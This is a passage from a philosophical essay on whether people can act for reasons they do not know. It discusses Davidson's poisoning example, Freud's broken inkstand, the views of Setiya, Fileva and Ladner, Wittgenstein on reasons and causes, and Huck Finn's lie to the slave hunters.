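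Even in 1963, Davidson did not claim that an action is intentional whenever a suitable desire and belief cause it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses a counterexample from Davidson's later paper "Freedom to Act" (1973), in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not let go on purpose. A reason must therefore cause an action in the right way. Speaks suggests that if nobody can say what that way is, Davidson may have left the word "because" as unexplained as his opponents did.

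### Two motives for poisoning Charles

Davidson thought that people can be wrong about which of their reasons they acted on. He imagined someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Suppose the poisoner is Charles's nephew. He pities his uncle, who is dying slowly, and he also wants his uncle's house. He believes the poison will end the pain and get him the house, so either desire would make sense of what he does. Now suppose that only his desire for the house led him to do it, and that pity alone would not have. On Davidson's theory, he then poisoned Charles because he wanted the house. He may sincerely believe he did it out of pity, which is more comfortable to believe, but his belief does not change what caused him to act.

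The nephew's sister thinks he did it for the house. She knows that he did nothing during the worst months of the illness and bought the poison on the day he heard that Charles meant to change his will. She can be justified in her view without knowing a scientific law that connects greed with poisoning. Davidson pointed out that someone can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Her evidence is weaker than the sight of a rock hitting glass, since her brother might have happened to act from pity that day. Still, she can be right, and have good grounds, when he is wrong. If both desires moved him, she and her brother are each partly right.

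Davidson did not think such mistakes were common. He accepted that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, and some of his critics argued that nobody could know a cause in that way. He replied that a single case is often enough to persuade people that one thing caused another. Speaks objects that this does not explain how an agent could have special knowledge of a cause. The objection seems fair, because someone who knows that the rock broke the window saw it happen, and agents do not usually observe their desires causing their actions. The causal theory does not explain why people are usually right about their reasons, though it easily explains how the nephew could be wrong about his.

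### Explaining "because" without causes

Davidson's opponents had tried to explain reasons without appealing to causes. A. I. Melden described a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Anyone who knows that a turn is coming and that drivers ought to signal can see what the raised arm means. Melden thought it needed no further explanation. Davidson replied that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. The driver might have known about the turn but raised his arm to wave to a friend.

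Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon later found better answers to Davidson's challenge. Capraru, who defends the causal theory in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that they met the challenge without it. Broadly, they explain the "because" by what the agent was aiming at. On such a view, the nephew acted for the sake of the house if he poisoned Charles to get it and not also to end the pain. We could tell his aim from what he would do if circumstances changed. If he would have put the bottle away on learning that Charles had left the house to a charity, but not on learning that a new drug would stop the pain, then he was after the house. Anscombe's test of telling the man at the pump that the poison is old works the same way.

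A causalist will ask why the nephew would have put the bottle away, and will answer that his desire for the house moved him. Capraru argues more generally that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. A non-causalist could reply that nobody would credit a person with desires that hardly ever showed in their conduct. This may explain why people's actions generally fit their desires, but it does not explain why the nephew acted on one desire and not the other, and here the causal theory still seems stronger. The sister doesn't need to settle this dispute. On either theory, her brother can be wrong about his aims as long as people can misjudge their own, and his behaviour when circumstances change is evidence of what they are.

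The carbon copier makes no such mistake. He can say at once, and correctly, why he is pressing so hard. He just doesn't know what he is doing, and his colleague can tell him by showing him the tenth sheet. The nephew, by contrast, knows what he is doing with the poison. If his sister tells him that he did it for the house, he can go on denying it, and she has no equally simple evidence to show him.

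## Freud's broken inkstand and motives the agent does not know

The nephew in Davidson's example may deny that he poisoned his uncle for the house, but he knows that he wants the house. Sigmund Freud, the Viennese neurologist who founded psychoanalysis, thought that people also act on wishes they do not know they have. In *Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), he gave as an example an incident in his own study.

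Freud had a plain marble inkstand with a glass inkwell that had a marble cover. His sister came in to see some new pieces in his collection of antiquities and remarked that the desk now looked very well apart from the inkstand, and that he must get a prettier one. Freud went out with her and came back some hours later. As he sat down to write, the hand holding his pen swept the inkwell's cover to the floor, where it broke. Philosophers who retell the story say he broke the inkstand itself, but the difference does not affect their arguments.

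Freud concluded that he had taken his sister to mean she would give him a better inkstand, and had broken the old one to make sure she did. He hardly ever broke anything, although his study was cramped and full of clay and stone objects. The movement looked clumsy but missed everything valuable nearby. He also took people's indifference to such damage as a sign that they had unconsciously intended it.

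This evidence is weak. The statuettes on the desk stood behind the inkstand and the cover was lying loose, so a clumsy movement could also have missed the statuettes. A man who has just heard that his inkstand is ugly may also not much mind breaking it by accident. Even if Freud was right about what moved his hand, it is still unclear whether he broke the inkstand for a reason.

### A wish that moves the hand

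Freud's explanation was that he wanted a new inkstand and believed his sister would buy him one if the old one broke, and that this desire and belief caused the movement that broke it. The simplest causal theory of action requires nothing more for someone to act for a reason. Freud's case also differs from that of Davidson's climber, whose hand loosened on the rope because a thought unnerved him. Kieran Setiya, who discusses the inkstand in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), points out that the desire guided Freud's arm as it swept the inkstand off the desk. Setiya nevertheless denies that Freud broke it intentionally or for a reason.

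Fileva (2013) agrees in *A Puzzle About Knowledge in Action*, and adds the case of a man who taps his foot while a colleague struggles to meet a deadline. He thinks of himself as a good officemate and will copy an article for her if she asks. But he unconsciously wants her to fail, and he taps to interrupt her. If she asks why he is tapping, he will say he didn't realise he was, which Anscombe counts as one way of refusing the question. The simple causal theory implies that he is tapping for a reason, which Fileva thinks is plainly wrong.

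David Velleman, who had used Freud's story earlier, traces the trouble to a confusion in Davidson's theory. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2004), he argues that Davidson confused being moved to act by a desire and a belief with responding to a consideration as if it justified acting. The first can happen without the second, so people can act from motives without acting for any reason. If Velleman is right, Freud's wish moved his hand, but Freud never treated the prospect of a present as counting in favour of the movement.

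Velleman explains how agents respond to reasons by their desire to understand themselves. Agents want to know what they are doing and have some grasp of why, and they normally hold back until they know what they are about to do. A reason for an action is a consideration that would help the agent make sense of doing it. When someone shopping for shoes remembers that he doesn't need any, his behaviour becomes harder for him to understand, so the thought is a reason against buying them. If Freud had thought "she'll replace it if it breaks", he could have made sense of knocking the inkstand over. He had no such thought, and his hand moved before he knew what it was going to do.

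The philosopher Al Mele complained that Velleman attends only to "full-blooded" actions. Velleman replied that people understand what an action is from the clearest examples, and that context determines how far behaviour can differ from these and still count as action. So Velleman can allow that Freud, in a loose sense, did something to the inkstand. Lumer (2019) similarly argues in *Unconscious Motives and Actions* that a Freudian slip might meet every condition of the causal theory through mental states that are all unconscious. Whether to call it an action is then debatable, but it is not one in the full sense, because the person's conscious self did not control it.

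### Knowing one's own reason

Setiya looks for the missing ingredient by elimination. He rejects the suggestion that Freud's case lacks only a decision, using the example of a law student who makes a decision and still does not act on the considerations that move him. The student's parents have pressed him into law, and he sincerely believes that he is suited to it. He works less than his classmates, often feels lethargic and never gets good grades, but he would never treat these facts as grounds for quitting. One day he decides to quit. His beliefs about his work have moved him unconsciously, and his decision strikes him as capricious. He quits on purpose, and his grades help to explain why, but they are not his reason for quitting.

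Setiya also rejects the suggestion that agents must regard their reasons as good ones. His counterexample is a philosopher who asks derisive questions at a talk to humiliate the speaker, while recognising that this is not a good reason to ask them. Unlike Freud and the law student, the philosopher knows why he is doing it. Setiya therefore concludes that acting for a reason includes knowing what one's reason is. Someone walking to the shops to buy a hammer does not have to investigate himself, as he would another person, to find out why he is going.

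Freud had to investigate himself, using his sister's remark, the path of his hand and his record of not breaking things. His sister could have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. Setiya's view explains well why breaking the inkstand seems so unlike an ordinary action. It also implies that an outsider can never know an agent's reason when the agent does not, because whatever moved the agent without his knowledge was not his reason. The law student's friends may understand his decision better than he does, but on this view they understand only its causes.

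Fileva tests this view with a case like Ruth's in which curiosity really is the main motive. After some hesitation, Jane opens a letter addressed to her younger sister Emma, believing that she is protecting Emma from somebody's dangerous influence. Jane deliberated, nobody forced her, and other people would hold her responsible. Fileva concludes that Jane acted for reasons although she was wrong about why she acted, and therefore that agents do not have to know their reasons.

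Setiya allowed that self-deceived action of this kind seems possible, but called it at best a marginal case of acting for a reason and thought people were right to be unsure how to describe it. Fileva finds the remark cryptic. If "marginal" means less than ideal, acting for a bad reason is marginal too, yet Setiya doesn't call it that. If it means rare, Fileva disagrees and offers everyday examples. An employer may hire a minority candidate as the best qualified, but partly to prove to himself that he is not a racist. An entrepreneur who thinks she loves risk may want to show her father that she can succeed. Even the man buying a hammer may be going now because he wants a break from work.

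These examples show that a hidden motive could easily be at work, but not how often one is. Psychologists have tried to find that out by experiment. There is a better defence of Setiya than calling such cases marginal. Jane knows that she is opening the envelope in order to read the letter, and is wrong only about why she wants to read it. Someone could argue that knowing this one reason makes her action different from Freud's. But then Setiya's requirement would apply only to the agent's most immediate reason, and an outsider could still know better than Jane why she wanted to read the letter.

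### An answer that may be false

Fileva weakens the requirement. To act for reasons, an agent must be able to give some answer to the question "Why?", which may be false but must make the action intelligible. If Jane said that she was opening Emma's letter to see the weather forecast, she would not be acting for reasons, and neither would a man who tried to learn the time from a clock in a painting. The agent must also be someone who would not have acted without an explanation to give herself, and she must know what she is doing under some fairly basic description, such as "opening a letter".

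On Fileva's account, Freud did not act for reasons, because he had no explanation for what he had done until he analysed it. She accepts the surprising consequence that he would have acted for reasons if he had knocked the inkstand off the desk believing that he wanted to see whether it would survive the fall, when he really wanted a new one.

It is hard to say what his reason would have been. It was not to test the inkstand, since that is not what moved him. Fileva also denies that unconscious mental states are themselves reasons, which seems to rule out his wish for a new inkstand. His belief about the test would explain why he did not stop himself, but not why he wanted the inkstand on the floor. Fileva's conditions may well describe when people feel entitled to act and when others will treat what they do as a reasoned action, but an outsider cannot use them to work out which reason to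 look for.

Fileva explains how an outsider, or Jane herself, might detect the curiosity. The letter is signed "K. Edwards". Jane thought it came from Keira Edwards, the friend whose influence worries her, but it is from Katherine Edwards, a business partner of Emma's. If Jane had wanted only to protect her sister, she should be relieved. Instead she is slightly disappointed, because Emma's business affairs were not what she wanted to read about.

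This works like Anscombe's test of telling the man at the pump that the poison is old, and it has the same weakness. Jane might be disappointed because she has broken her sister's trust for nothing, or because she had hoped for proof that Keira is as bad as she thinks. Someone who knew Jane well could look for further signs. If she skipped the business news but read a paragraph of harmless gossip twice, the case for curiosity would be much stronger. Freud swept his hand only once, so an observer has no such series of reactions.

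### What an honest agent would accept

Other philosophers think that unconscious motives can themselves be an agent's reasons. Fileva names Jennifer Church among those who have treated Freudian explanations this way. Church still finds something deeply puzzling in the idea of reasons that people do not know about. Matthews (2005) replies in *Unconscious Reasons* that the idea is perfectly familiar. A good tennis player has reasons for her movements, but does not think them through and may be unable to put them into words even afterwards. If people had to think through their reasons before doing anything, they would first need to think through their reasons for doing that thinking, and they would never act.

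This argument, which Matthews takes from Gilbert Ryle, proves only that people can act on reasons without rehearsing them. The tennis player isn't wrong about what she is trying to do. In Matthews's other example, which is closer to Freud's, a man gives money to a beggar and believes he is acting on high moral principle, when perhaps he wants other people to see him doing the right thing. Everyone can understand this story, as Matthews says, but someone who sides with Setiya can understand it and still deny that the man's vanity was his reason.

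Ladner, in *Unconscious motives and intentional action*, proposes that a hidden motive bears on what someone does intentionally when it is among the action's causes and the agent, if she were honest and aware of it, would believe that it was her reason. Ladner imagines a Brutus who thinks he is plotting against Caesar to save the Roman Republic, but who also unconsciously envies Caesar's popularity and believes that killing him will bring similar acclaim. If this Brutus faced his envy honestly, he might be ashamed enough to call off the plot, but he would still see that wanting Caesar's popularity had given him a reason to kill Caesar.

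Some hidden motives fail Ladner's test. John Wilkes Booth, who shot Abraham Lincoln, came from a family of famous actors. In one of Ladner's versions, Booth unconsciously identifies Lincoln with his own father, whom he resents. If he discovered this, he would not see his resentment as any reason to shoot the president. In another version, he unconsciously wants to outdo his father and brother with a spectacular killing in a theatre. He would recognise that motive as a reason, though it is just as well hidden. Ladner also imagines a Booth who wrongly thinks he cares about the South. This man seems almost to be sleepwalking until one notices that his wish for fame gives the killing a purpose.

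Setiya could object that Ladner's test shows only what *would* be Brutus's reason if he knew about his envy. Ladner answers that a desire for acclaim and a belief about how to get it fit together just as rationally when the agent is unaware of them. This seems persuasive for deliberate actions, because a hidden aim can guide a plan in detail, as the wish for an audience might have guided Booth's choice of a theatre. An outsider could look for such details, but they may have other explanations. Ladner notes that Booth also knew the president's box would be poorly guarded.

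The inkstand case shows that Ladner's condition needs a restriction. Freud did become aware of his wish, or believed he did, and agreed that it made sense of the breakage. Wanting a better inkstand is no less rational than wanting Caesar's popularity. But Freud never chose to swing his arm, and being able to see the point of the movement later hardly makes it intentional. The cases of Brutus and Booth don't raise this difficulty, because both men are already acting deliberately when the hidden motive affects them. In a 1981 doctoral thesis, *Reason, Motivation and Behaviour*, Burwood similarly argues that some unconsciously motivated behaviour is as rational and intentional as anything people do, while slips of the tongue are merely caused.

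### Wittgenstein on agreeing to a reason

Ladner asks what the agent would accept under ideal conditions, whereas Wittgenstein had earlier connected reasons with what the agent actually accepts. Wittgenstein set out the idea in lectures of 1932–33, which Alice Ambrose edited for publication as Wittgenstein's *Lectures on Philosophy* (1979). He was discussing Freud's theory of jokes rather than the inkstand. Freud held that a joke lets people express something they conceal, such as a desire to slander someone, and that psychoanalysis can show a person why he laughed.

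Wittgenstein thought that Freud had muddled reasons with causes. An analyst counts an explanation of a laugh as successful when the person who laughed agrees with it, but physics has no such test. Even if the laugh had a cause, the person's agreement would not show what it was, because people find causes by experiment. The explanation he agrees to must therefore give his reason for laughing. Wittgenstein compared the analyst to a critic who explains what is wrong with a piece of music by placing it beside other pieces, and who succeeds when the listener hears the fault and agrees.

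G. E. Moore attended the lectures, and his account (Moore 1955) contains the same argument. Moore also reports Wittgenstein's complaint that this confusion had led Freud's disciples to make "an abominable mess". According to both records, Wittgenstein accepted that the person was not thinking of the reason when he laughed. People may call the reason "subconscious", but in Moore's version the label does not describe what was happening at that moment. Freud wrote as if he had discovered unconscious hatreds in the mind. Wittgenstein thought this misleading because it suggests that an unconscious hatred differs from a conscious one only as an unseen chair differs from a seen one.

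By this criterion, the wish for a new inkstand seems to become Freud's reason once he agrees to it, which Velleman and Setiya deny. They may be using the word "reason" differently. *Wittgenstein on Freud's 'abominable mess' (1990)* distinguishes two things Wittgenstein meant by a reason. Sometimes he meant what people say when asked why they did something, and sometimes what an experience meant to them when they thought about it further. Freud might truly say that the breakage had come to seem to him like an "execution" of the inkstand, his own word for it, but that would not settle whether the wish had moved his arm.

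Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, argues that many readers are wrong to take Wittgenstein to hold that a reason can never be a cause. Browne uses the example of two people who turn left at a signpost. One follows the sign. The other has never heard of signposts, and finds that the sight of a tapered plank makes him decide to turn left. Only the first can explain her turn by saying that the sign pointed that way, but this doesn't imply that the sign had no effect on her. If the same wish can be both a person's reason for an act and a cause of it, then he can agree that he acted on the wish when an experiment indicates that it had no effect, or deny it when an experiment indicates that it did, and Wittgenstein's remarks don't settle which to believe.

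### Before the patient agrees

Suppose an analyst has worked out why a patient laughed but has not yet told him. For a causal theorist, the analyst may already know the reason if the evidence is good enough, and the patient's agreement would be one more piece of evidence. If agreement is part of what makes something a reason, it is less clear what the analyst could know before the patient agrees. Perhaps the analyst knows only which explanation the patient will accept, much as someone may guess the word a friend is searching for before the friend confirms it.

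Moore reports Wittgenstein as saying that Freud had genius and might therefore sometimes find the reason for a dream. *Wittgenstein on Freud's 'abominable mess'* discusses what kind of genius this was. It may have been a talent for descriptions that strike the dreamer as exactly right, or a skill like that of Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who infers where a thief has hidden a letter. A detective's inference can be right even if nobody confesses, but a description of the first kind fails if it never strikes the dreamer as right.

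In one case in Freud's book, the agent could hardly have helped to explain his own action. A young engineer and his friend F. were working on a laboratory experiment that took more of their time than they had expected. F. said half jokingly that he hoped the machine would break down so that they could go home. F. was in charge of a valve, and when the leader shouted "Stop!" he turned it hard in the wrong direction and burst a pipe. Later F. could not remember what he had said, so the engineer had evidence about F.'s wishes that F. had lost. F.'s disagreement would be a poor reason to ignore that evidence, but relying on it would be rash, because the shout could also explain why he turned the valve the wrong way.

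Freud once reproached a friend because of what he took to be signs of the friend's unconscious activity. The friend was offended and wrote to tell him not to psychoanalyse his friends, and Freud admitted that the friend was right. The friend may have been objecting only to Freud's manners. But even a denial would not have refuted an interpretation of unconscious motives, because people who are unaware of a motive can be expected to deny it.

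### How suggestion could produce agreement

A patient's agreement is hardly better evidence if the analyst has brought it about. Patients come for help and usually believe that the analyst understands them better than they understand themselves. The analyst may repeat an interpretation for months and treat each denial as resistance to an unwelcome truth. A patient might well give in even if the interpretation was wrong, just as Kate believed what her therapist mistakenly said about her mother. Agreement supports an interpretation only to the extent that the patient would have been less likely to agree if it had been false.

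Suggestion creates a difficulty for Wittgenstein's criterion, which holds that a patient's agreement makes something his reason. On the causal theory, a persuasive analyst can give the patient a false belief about his reasons. On Wittgenstein's criterion, the analyst seems able to give him the reason itself, and a rival with a different theory could have given him another. Wittgenstein could reply that agreement under pressure does not count. But whether pressure produced the agreement is a question about its cause, which by Wittgenstein's own account is a matter for experiment.

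Adolf Grünbaum, who pressed the demand for experiment harder than Freud's other critics, held that only "controlled enquiry" could make Freud's causal claims credible, according to the London Review of Books' *Through the Psychoanalytoscope*. *Wittgenstein on Freud's 'abominable mess'* finds this too strict, but also thinks Grünbaum's opponents give the patient's word too much weight. Someone may come to see that all his life he has felt like an unprepared schoolboy, praying for the lesson to end before the teacher calls on him. It would be strange if this told him nothing about why he had acted as he had. The essay also suggests that a patient may credit his better state of mind to his sessions, just as a weightlifter may credit his bigger muscles to his exercises.

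The schoolboy example is persuasive when the patient arrives at the comparison himself and it explains things that he and the analyst had not discussed. The weightlifter example is less persuasive, because patients can feel better after accepting a false explanation. Burwood notes that people sometimes accept an explanation of their behaviour while the motive still seems alien to them. Such people have taken the analyst's word, or weighed the evidence as an observer would, without knowing the motive in the way that the man going to buy a hammer knows what he is going for.

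One protection against suggestion is to gather evidence that does not depend on the agent's agreement. Hans Sachs, a colleague whom Freud quotes, often took out the wrong key at a door and decided to keep count. He regularly took out his house key at the office, but only once took out his office key at home, on an evening when he was tired and knew that a guest was waiting. The pattern fits a wish to be at home, and Sachs recorded it without anyone persuading him of that explanation. But he kept the house key in his waistcoat and the much larger office key in his trousers, so the house key may have been easier to reach. He could have tested this by swapping the pockets. Freud had only one broken inkstand cover to explain, and he was both the analyst who proposed the explanation and the patient who agreed to it.

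## Huckleberry Finn and acting for a reason one does not recognise as a reason

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck does something admirable but attributes it to weakness. Some philosophers think that he acted for a good reason without recognising it as one.

Huck Finn, who is 13 or 14, is running away from a violent father. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who escaped from slavery after overhearing that his owner, Miss Watson, meant to sell him. In chapter XVI they are nearing the place where Jim will be free, and Huck begins to feel that he is robbing Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Jim then says he will buy his wife and children, or have someone steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck is shocked and decides to report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". As he paddles off, Jim calls after him that Huck is his only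 friend and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Two armed men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them, but the words won't come, and he says, "He's white." To keep them from looking for themselves, he leads them to believe that the man is his father and has smallpox.

Huck goes back to the raft feeling low, because he is sure he has done wrong. Then he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves to do whatever comes handiest in future.

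### What Huck knows about himself

Huck knows that he is lying to the men to keep them away from Jim, and that Jim is his friend. He would struggle only to explain why he saved Jim when he believed he ought to hand him over. His own explanation is that he wasn't "man enough" to do his duty.

That answer might be wrong in two ways. Huck may not know which fact about Jim moved him, and so not know his own motivating reason. Or he may know what moved him but fail to see that it justified what he did, which would be a mistake about morality. People can make moral mistakes while knowing their own minds perfectly well, so an outsider would understand Huck's motivating reason better than he does only in the first case.

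### Sympathy against conscience

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, introduced the episode to philosophers as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he meant any feeling for another person, as distinct from a judgement about what to do. A mother whose sick child screams and clings to her may long to keep the doctor away without thinking that she ought to. Bennett pointed out that every reason Huck mentions supports his conscience. Huck says that Miss Watson had done nothing to him, that he knew Jim was running away, and that Jim's children belonged to a man he had never met. On the side of sympathy, Huck reports only that he slowed down and felt sick.

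On this reading, Huck understands himself quite well. He thinks a soft feeling kept him from his duty, and Bennett disagrees with him only about what his duty was. Readers know better than Huck about slavery, but they don't understand why he acted any better than he does.

Huck gives no reasons for helping Jim, but this is weaker evidence that he had none than it looks, because he tells the story himself and can give only the reasons he can put into words. He also feels sick just after Jim speaks of friendship and a kept promise. This suggests that he is responding to what Jim said, although he may simply pity a man who trusts him so much.

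### Doing right while believing it wrong

Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement of what it would be best to do. In 1999 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder coined the term "inverse akrasia" for cases where that judgement is mistaken and the akratic act is right. Someone might do the right thing against their judgement out of fear or absent-mindedness, but Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* (2002) that Huck acts for the reasons that make his action right.

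According to Arpaly, Huck keeps noticing during the journey that Jim talks as he does, shares his superstitions and is ignorant of the same things. Huck never thinks about these similarities, but they give him the impression that Jim is a person like himself. Arpaly's evidence is that Huck has already apologised to Jim, which would be unthinkable if Huck saw Jim as his society did. Huck is the reverse of someone who holds liberal opinions but crosses the road when a person of another race approaches. When the slave hunters appear, Huck is reluctant to betray Jim largely because he sees him as a person. Arpaly thinks Huck knows neither that this is a good reason nor that he is acting on it.

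In *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, Harman (2007) describes another of Arpaly's examples, in which a woman abandons her doctorate in chemistry and thinks she is being weak-willed. She has in fact gradually noticed that chemistry doesn't suit her, and she later realises that this is why she left. She is very like Setiya's law student, whose poor grades, Setiya held, were not his reason for quitting. But she comes to accept what she noticed as grounds for leaving, while he would never accept his grades as grounds. Huck resembles the law student here, because he never comes to doubt that slavery is right. If an agent's reason must be something he would accept as a reason, it is doubtful that Jim's being a person was Huck's reason. On a causal theory of action, it could be his reason if it moved him in the right way.

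In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly offers a more everyday case. Ted believes that drinking is immoral, but he buys a drink for his friend Clarissa, who is having a crisis, because he sees that it would help her to talk. But Ted knows why he bought the drink and is wrong only about morality, so his case doesn't show that people act on considerations without knowing which ones.

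The same paper proposes a test of what a good person cares about. Suppose a clever teacher convinces her that morality requires something she has always rightly refused to do. She will start doing it if she cares about doing whatever is right, but will go on refusing if she cares about the things that made it wrong, such as other people's well-being. Huck's upbringing has in effect put him through this test, and he refuses to give Jim up. His refusal shows that he didn't lie out of a desire to do right, at least if he was sure that lying was wrong. It doesn't show whether pity, friendship or a perception of Jim as a person moved him instead.

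### Whether Huck did right by accident

In *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, Taylor (2012) reports James Montmarquet's objection that Huck's action was not praiseworthy, because Huck did not believe he should help Jim. On this Aristotelian view, an admirable action must rest on a correct judgement, and Huck is at most blameless for lacking one. Taylor rejects this view by appealing to people's everyday moral responses to one another. Even if Montmarquet is right about praise, Huck may still have helped Jim because Jim was a person.

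Zoë Johnson King objects that people do something accidentally if they have no idea that they are doing it, so if Arpaly is right about Huck, he did the right thing by accident. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, replies with the example of riding a bicycle. To turn without skidding, a cyclist first steers briefly the other way. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so it is no accident. Holton adds that this is a poor model for Huck, because cyclists steer the other way too quickly to notice, whereas Huck notices his change of plan and worries about it.

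In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh asks why Jim's being a person would move Huck if Huck sees nothing morally important in it. Singh answers that Huck tacitly does see it as a moral reason, although he describes his action as a failure. This makes Huck easier to understand, but it attributes a second unconscious attitude to him based on the same few pages.

### Twain's own account of Huck

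Holton calls the condition that Arpaly and Schroeder attribute to Huck "moral blindsight". In textbook cases of blindsight, people can avoid obstacles although they are not aware of seeing them. Someone with moral blindsight would act for a moral reason without being aware of doing so. Holton doesn't think this is impossible, but he doubts there are realistic examples and thinks Huck isn't one.

Part of Holton's evidence comes from a tour on which Twain read the episode aloud. In an 1895 introduction, Twain said that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". He also added lines to his reading copy. After Jim calls out to him, Huck says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." A little later he says that he "just let go and give up". If so, Huck was not acting against his own judgement when he lied, because he no longer had one. He had resolved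 to report Jim but did not, which Holton counts as weakness of will but not as akrasia.

In a passage that Twain wrote for the tour in 1896, Huck tells his conscience that it would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and that it now means to do the same because he didn't. Holton infers that Huck must already have felt some moral claim on Jim's side, since otherwise he would have had nothing to feel guilty about if he had given Jim up. The inference is reasonable, but Huck's guilt doesn't always follow his beliefs. Later in the novel, he feels to blame for something he knows he had no part in.

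The additions are also weaker evidence about the novel than about the tour, which began more than ten years after Twain published the book. In the novel, Huck says only that he wasn't sure whether he was glad to have set out, and afterwards that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Holton takes "wrong" to mean wrong according to Huck's conscience. That is possible, but a reader with only the novel would more naturally think Huck believed he had done wrong.

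Holton also gives general reasons to expect moral blindsight to be rare. People like to think well of themselves, so someone with a creditable motive has a strong incentive to notice it. When people deceive themselves, they usually claim better motives than they had, as when the nephew in Davidson's example tells himself that he poisoned his uncle out of pity. Holton thinks that sympathy tends to produce moral belief much as sight produces belief about what is in front of us. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines go on looking unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, someone who feels for a runaway slave will find it hard not to think that helping the slave is right, whatever his own principles.

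These points apply less well to Huck than to most people. He blames his upbringing for his inability to learn to do right, and a boy who expects to be bad may easily mistake a good motive for one more failing. But Holton finds no better example. Arpaly and Schroeder had also cited Neoptolemus, who in Sophocles' play *Philoctetes* tricks a man out of his bow and then gives it back, and Oskar Schindler, the German industrialist who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis. Neoptolemus knew all along that the trick was dishonourable. Thomas Keneally, who based his book about Schindler on interviews with his former workers, described him as disgusted from 1939 onwards by the persecution. If Holton is right about Huck too, Huck felt the pull of his reason but was unsure whether to trust it.

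### What a novel can prove

Holton distinguishes three uses of fiction in philosophy. A story can illustrate something that people already know exists, show that something is possible, or give readers a case to test their reactions against. Arpaly holds that her argument doesn't depend on whether she has understood Twain correctly, because people can still agree that Huck would deserve credit if his motives were as she describes. That is a fair defence of a claim about credit, but it doesn't support the claim that real people act on moral reasons without knowing it, because an author can give a character any motives.

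Readers' reactions don't settle the matter either. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Huck vs. Jojo*, complain that many philosophers have assumed what people's reactions to Huck are. Even if everyone reacted the same way, that would show what people admire rather than what moved Huck.

A better reason to take the novel seriously is that Twain drew on his own childhood in Missouri, where he accepted slavery as nearly everyone around him did. Holton quotes his memory of seeing, at ten, a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore for doing something awkwardly. Twain believed the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed to him "somehow wrong". If he remembered this accurately some fifty years later, it is a real case of someone responding to a moral consideration he couldn't explain. But Twain did sense that the killing was wrong, so his case is closer to what Holton says of Huck than to moral blindsight.

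### Reading the rest of the book

Readers who claim to know Huck's reason better than he does cannot rely on chapter XVI alone, because every reading of Huck fits it. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, therefore looks at what Huck does in the rest of the book, especially the last eleven chapters. In those chapters Jim is a prisoner on a plantation, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom wants an escape like those in adventure stories, so for three weeks they leave Jim locked in a cabin and fill it with rats, snakes and spiders. They also hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food. It damages his teeth when he bites on it, and Huck remarks that nothing could have worked better.

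If pity alone moved Huck in chapter XVI, we would expect him to do most for Jim when he can see Jim suffering. But in chapter XXXI, when Jim is locked up elsewhere, Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, then tears it up and decides to free him even if it means going to hell. Later, when Huck sees Jim suffering in the cabin where he is held, he does very little for him.

If Huck had seen that Jim was a person like himself and acted on that, one would expect him to start seeing other slaves the same way. Clarke finds little sign of this. Huck sympathises with the unknown owner of Jim's children, not with the children. He shows no particular concern for the dozen or so other slaves he later meets, although he disapproves of a sale that separates a family. Near the end, Jim gives up his chance of freedom to stay with Tom, who has been shot, and Huck concludes that Jim is "white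 inside". He makes an exception for Jim but still believes other black people are inferior.

Clarke suggests that by chapter XVI Huck has unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than slaves usually get. We could test this reading against Arpaly's if Huck were offered a safe way to return Jim to slavery near his wife and children. Huck should accept the offer if Clarke is right, but should still be reluctant if Arpaly is. The letter to Miss Watson comes closest to such a test, but Huck knows she had planned to sell Jim away from his family, so he might tear it up on either reading.

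A simpler explanation is that Huck lied because Jim was his friend and trusted him. Arpaly herself says that Huck believes in loyalty to friends but thinks property rights outweigh it. If so, he acted on something he already recognised as a reason, though he thought it the weaker one. This would explain why he felt sick when Jim mentioned the promise, and why his concern hardly extends beyond Jim. It fits Holton's reading well, but it doesn't make Huck's treatment of Jim in the cabin any easier to understand.

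Huck says he failed to turn Jim in because he hadn't "the spunk of a rabbit". Readers have good reason to reject this explanation, since a coward probably wouldn't have told an elaborate lie to two armed men, or later risked hell for Jim. So an outsider can have good evidence that an agent's account of himself is wrong without knowing which account is right.

Holton largely sets the last chapters aside because Twain seems to stop portraying Huck's mind with any care in them. Clarke follows critics who read them as an allegory of how white Americans treated black people after the Civil War. If either is right, those chapters may be better evidence of Twain's purposes than of Huck's motives. Someone trying to understand a real person can't set conduct aside on such grounds and has to account for everything that person did.

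## Caesar at the Rubicon and understanding an agent who cannot be asked

Huck Finn tells his readers what went through his mind when he lied to the slave hunters. Julius Caesar left no such record of the night in January 49 BC when he led a legion across the Rubicon, the small river between his province and Italy. His own history of the civil war that followed does not mention the river.

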